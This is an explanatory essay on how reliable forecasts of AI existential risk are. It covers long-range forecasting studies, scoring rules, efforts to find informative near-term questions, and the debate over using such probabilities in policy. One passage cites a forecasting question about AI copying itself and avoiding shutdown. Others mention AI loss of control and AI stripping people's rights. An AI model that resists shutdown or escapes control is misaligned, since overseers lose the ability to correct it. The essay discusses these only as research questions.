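Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other forecasters, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just raising the alarm more often. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092 for everyone else. As forecasts got longer, errors about borders also grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about proliferation. If that growth continued, then soon after the 50-year mark, forecasts of border changes would be no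 better than always answering 50%.

So some people can make useful forecasts 25 years ahead on at least some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects with known warning signs to give the forecasters a fair chance. They also warn against drawing broad conclusions from such a small study. A proliferation specialist in 1997 could see which countries had weapons programmes and felt threatened, and knew how earlier countries had built the bomb. Nobody has a comparable record of countries or companies losing control of AI.

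The study also provides no evidence about the small probabilities that matter most in projections of loss of control. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who thought a risk was 4% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million.

Many forecasters also raised their estimates too slowly as the period got longer. Those who gave an event a 10% chance or more within five years usually gave it a lower chance over 10 and 25 years than a constant hazard would imply. Proliferation specialists came closest to the constant-hazard figures. If forecasters of AI risk have the same habit, their estimates for 2050 could be too low even if their estimates for 2030 are right.

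### The nuclear war question

In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which resembles loss of control more closely. It had not happened since 1945. The proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance that it would happen within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better.

If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have done worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale. Forecasters who give a catastrophe a lower probability score better as long as it doesn't happen.

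They recommend the logarithmic score for such events. If a forecaster gives an event probability f, the penalty is −ln(f) if it happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second forecaster's penalty is twice as large. This gives forecasters a reason not to dismiss a disaster too confidently.

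### Old technology forecasts

Forecasters have been making long-range predictions about technology for decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why it is hard to use these predictions as a much larger track record. Many are too vague to score. Others are precise, but the information needed to check them may be secret, unreliable or no longer collected.

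One of its examples is a 1980 prediction that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The prediction was about 4% too high, but it overestimated the increase by about 12%. Without a stated margin of error or probability, readers can't tell whether the prediction was right or how confident the forecaster was.

Population is also much easier to predict than loss of control, because most people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980. Even a good record on such questions would be weak evidence that forecasters can predict events with no precedent.

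### Finding questions that matter

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change people's estimates of the distant risk. For this to work, the estimates have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 2%, gives some event a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and would raise the estimate to 6% if it did. The estimate must then fall to 1.56% if the event doesn't happen, because the later estimates have to average out to today's:

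0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1.56% = 2%.

A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecaster's estimate by a lot. An event that would triple the estimate is nearly useless as an indicator if it has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds about human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecasts if it happened or didn't. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

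Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the others, a statistically significant difference. Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The nine-times difference is small in absolute terms. On the study's scale, 100% is the most that any question could reveal. The best question from the websites, about success in aligning highly capable AI, scored 0.28%. The best new question for 2030 asks whether AI systems will take away important rights or services on a large scale, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It scored 3.55%, so knowing the answer would leave nearly all of the uncertainty in place. The top score, 6.34%, went to a question about AI causing large-scale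 deaths by 2050 without an effective response.

These scores also depend on people correctly predicting how they will react. A sceptic might expect to become much more worried after a serious incident, then explain it away when it happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this once the questions start to resolve. The superforecasters who rated the questions were also relatively sceptical about AI risk. The experts, who were more worried, cared more about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, so a set of questions that is informative for one group may be of little use to the other.

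### Why the two sides stay apart

The institute ran an adversarial collaboration to find near-term questions that would bring sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, and concerned experts closer together. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not why their estimates changed.

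The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that the two groups had not simply misunderstood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the concerned group would become less worried if none did. Yet for a typical pair of participants who were 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the best questions was expected to close the gap by only about 1.2 points.

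An example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and thinks a finding of dangerous abilities is 50% likely. Their estimate would rise to 24% with the finding and fall to 16% without it. A sceptic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.12%, thinks the finding is 30% likely, and would move to 0.3% with it or 0.04% without it. If the true chance of the finding is 40%, the concerned forecaster's later estimate will average 19.2% and the sceptic's will hardly change. The gap between them closes by less than one percentage point on average, and if the finding occurs, the gap widens from about 20 points to almost 24.

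In this example, the gap between the two forecasters closes on average only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. If they both gave it a 40% chance and were right, neither one's estimate would change on average. People who agree about the next few years but disagree about the following decades can't settle their argument by waiting until 2030.

### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

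The 2022 tournament's reciprocal scoring can reward people for hiding what they think. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between a forecaster's answer and the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. Someone who believes the risk is 8% but expects that median to be 2% will do best by answering 2%.

This can still produce honest answers if forecasters can't easily guess what others will say, because their best strategy is then to study the evidence carefully and assume the others will do the same. Researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

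In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this method works for AI risk. Extra effort helps only if there is more evidence to find, and they think there is little. Forecasters can also now look up the tournament's results. If everyone in the next tournament copied the earlier experts' 5% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, they would all receive perfect scores without adding any new information.

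Even honest agreement doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. Averaging many answers removes mistakes that go in different directions but not mistakes that everyone makes. Both groups in the tournament gave the Mathematical Olympiad result less than a 10% chance. Rewarding them for predicting each other's answers would not have corrected this shared mistake.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

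Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI well enough for governments to rely on it. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, but no past cases resemble extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. That leaves personal judgement, but in the tournament the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters.

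They also argue that a good track record can't make up for this, because it may not show that someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One reports them exactly, while the other never goes below 1%. If they answer different questions, each needs on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the exact forecaster has a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, each needs about a trillion.

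These numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough for the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if all the questions were about events below 1%. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But their more basic objection still holds, because someone who is good at estimating the chance of rare floods or bank failures may still know nothing useful about AI.

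They expect estimates of AI risk to be too high, partly because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also encourage high answers from people who are unsure. A forecaster who considers 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally likely to be the right figure gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 3.7%, although the median is 1%. This last point is weaker than the others because the mean is the correct overall probability, as it is when averaging forecasters who are equally likely to be right. It misleads only readers who mistake it for the forecaster's most likely value.

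They think a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to explain why, and that an expert's unexplained estimate of 10% isn't good enough. They would reject restrictions on AI development and favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They still think predictions of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful if the questions are precise.

### The strongest replies

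One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim is also a prediction with no track record behind it. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can know which policies raise it.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities as a clearer way to express beliefs that people hold anyway, because a word such as "negligible" can mean very different things to different readers. Numbers also show how beliefs change as evidence arrives. Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. This is a good argument for forecasting a war that may be weeks away, with troops already gathering at the border,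 but a weaker one for forecasting an event decades away, when forecasters may not know which evidence matters.

An example in the same reply unintentionally shows another advantage of numbers, which is that they can expose inconsistencies that phrases like "extremely unlikely" and "more worried" would hide. In the example, a forecaster puts extinction from AI at one in a million, considers a huge AI-enabled cyberattack 1% likely, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the forecaster's estimate.

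Another proposal in the reply is to judge people by their record on near-term AI questions. The tournament results only partly support this. Superforecasters were more surprised by AI progress than experts were, but overall accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-term risk.

Rough estimates can also be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. The measure is worth funding if the risk is above 0.02%, so someone who believes the risk is 0.1% and someone who believes it is 10% should both support it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. If the measure costs $1 trillion, the threshold is 2%, and only the second person should support it. The calculation still requires an estimate of how much the measure would reduce the risk, which is often as uncertain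 as the risk itself.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) would keep asking for probabilities but would also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He gives the example of a six-sided die on which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star at one third. But the die could have anywhere from one to four stars, so the probability could be as low as one sixth or as high as two thirds. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility.

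Two people could both answer 25% in a survey about the chance of an AI catastrophe, even if one of them has hardly any evidence. The first might think the evidence is complete and supports a one-in-four chance. The second might assign 0.1% to evidence for a catastrophe, 0.3% to evidence against it, and 99.6% to ignorance. The second person's Belief is then 0.1% and their Plausibility is 99.7%. This range represents the uncertainty better than 25% does, but it is also a personal judgement, and it is wide enough to be compatible with almost any policy.
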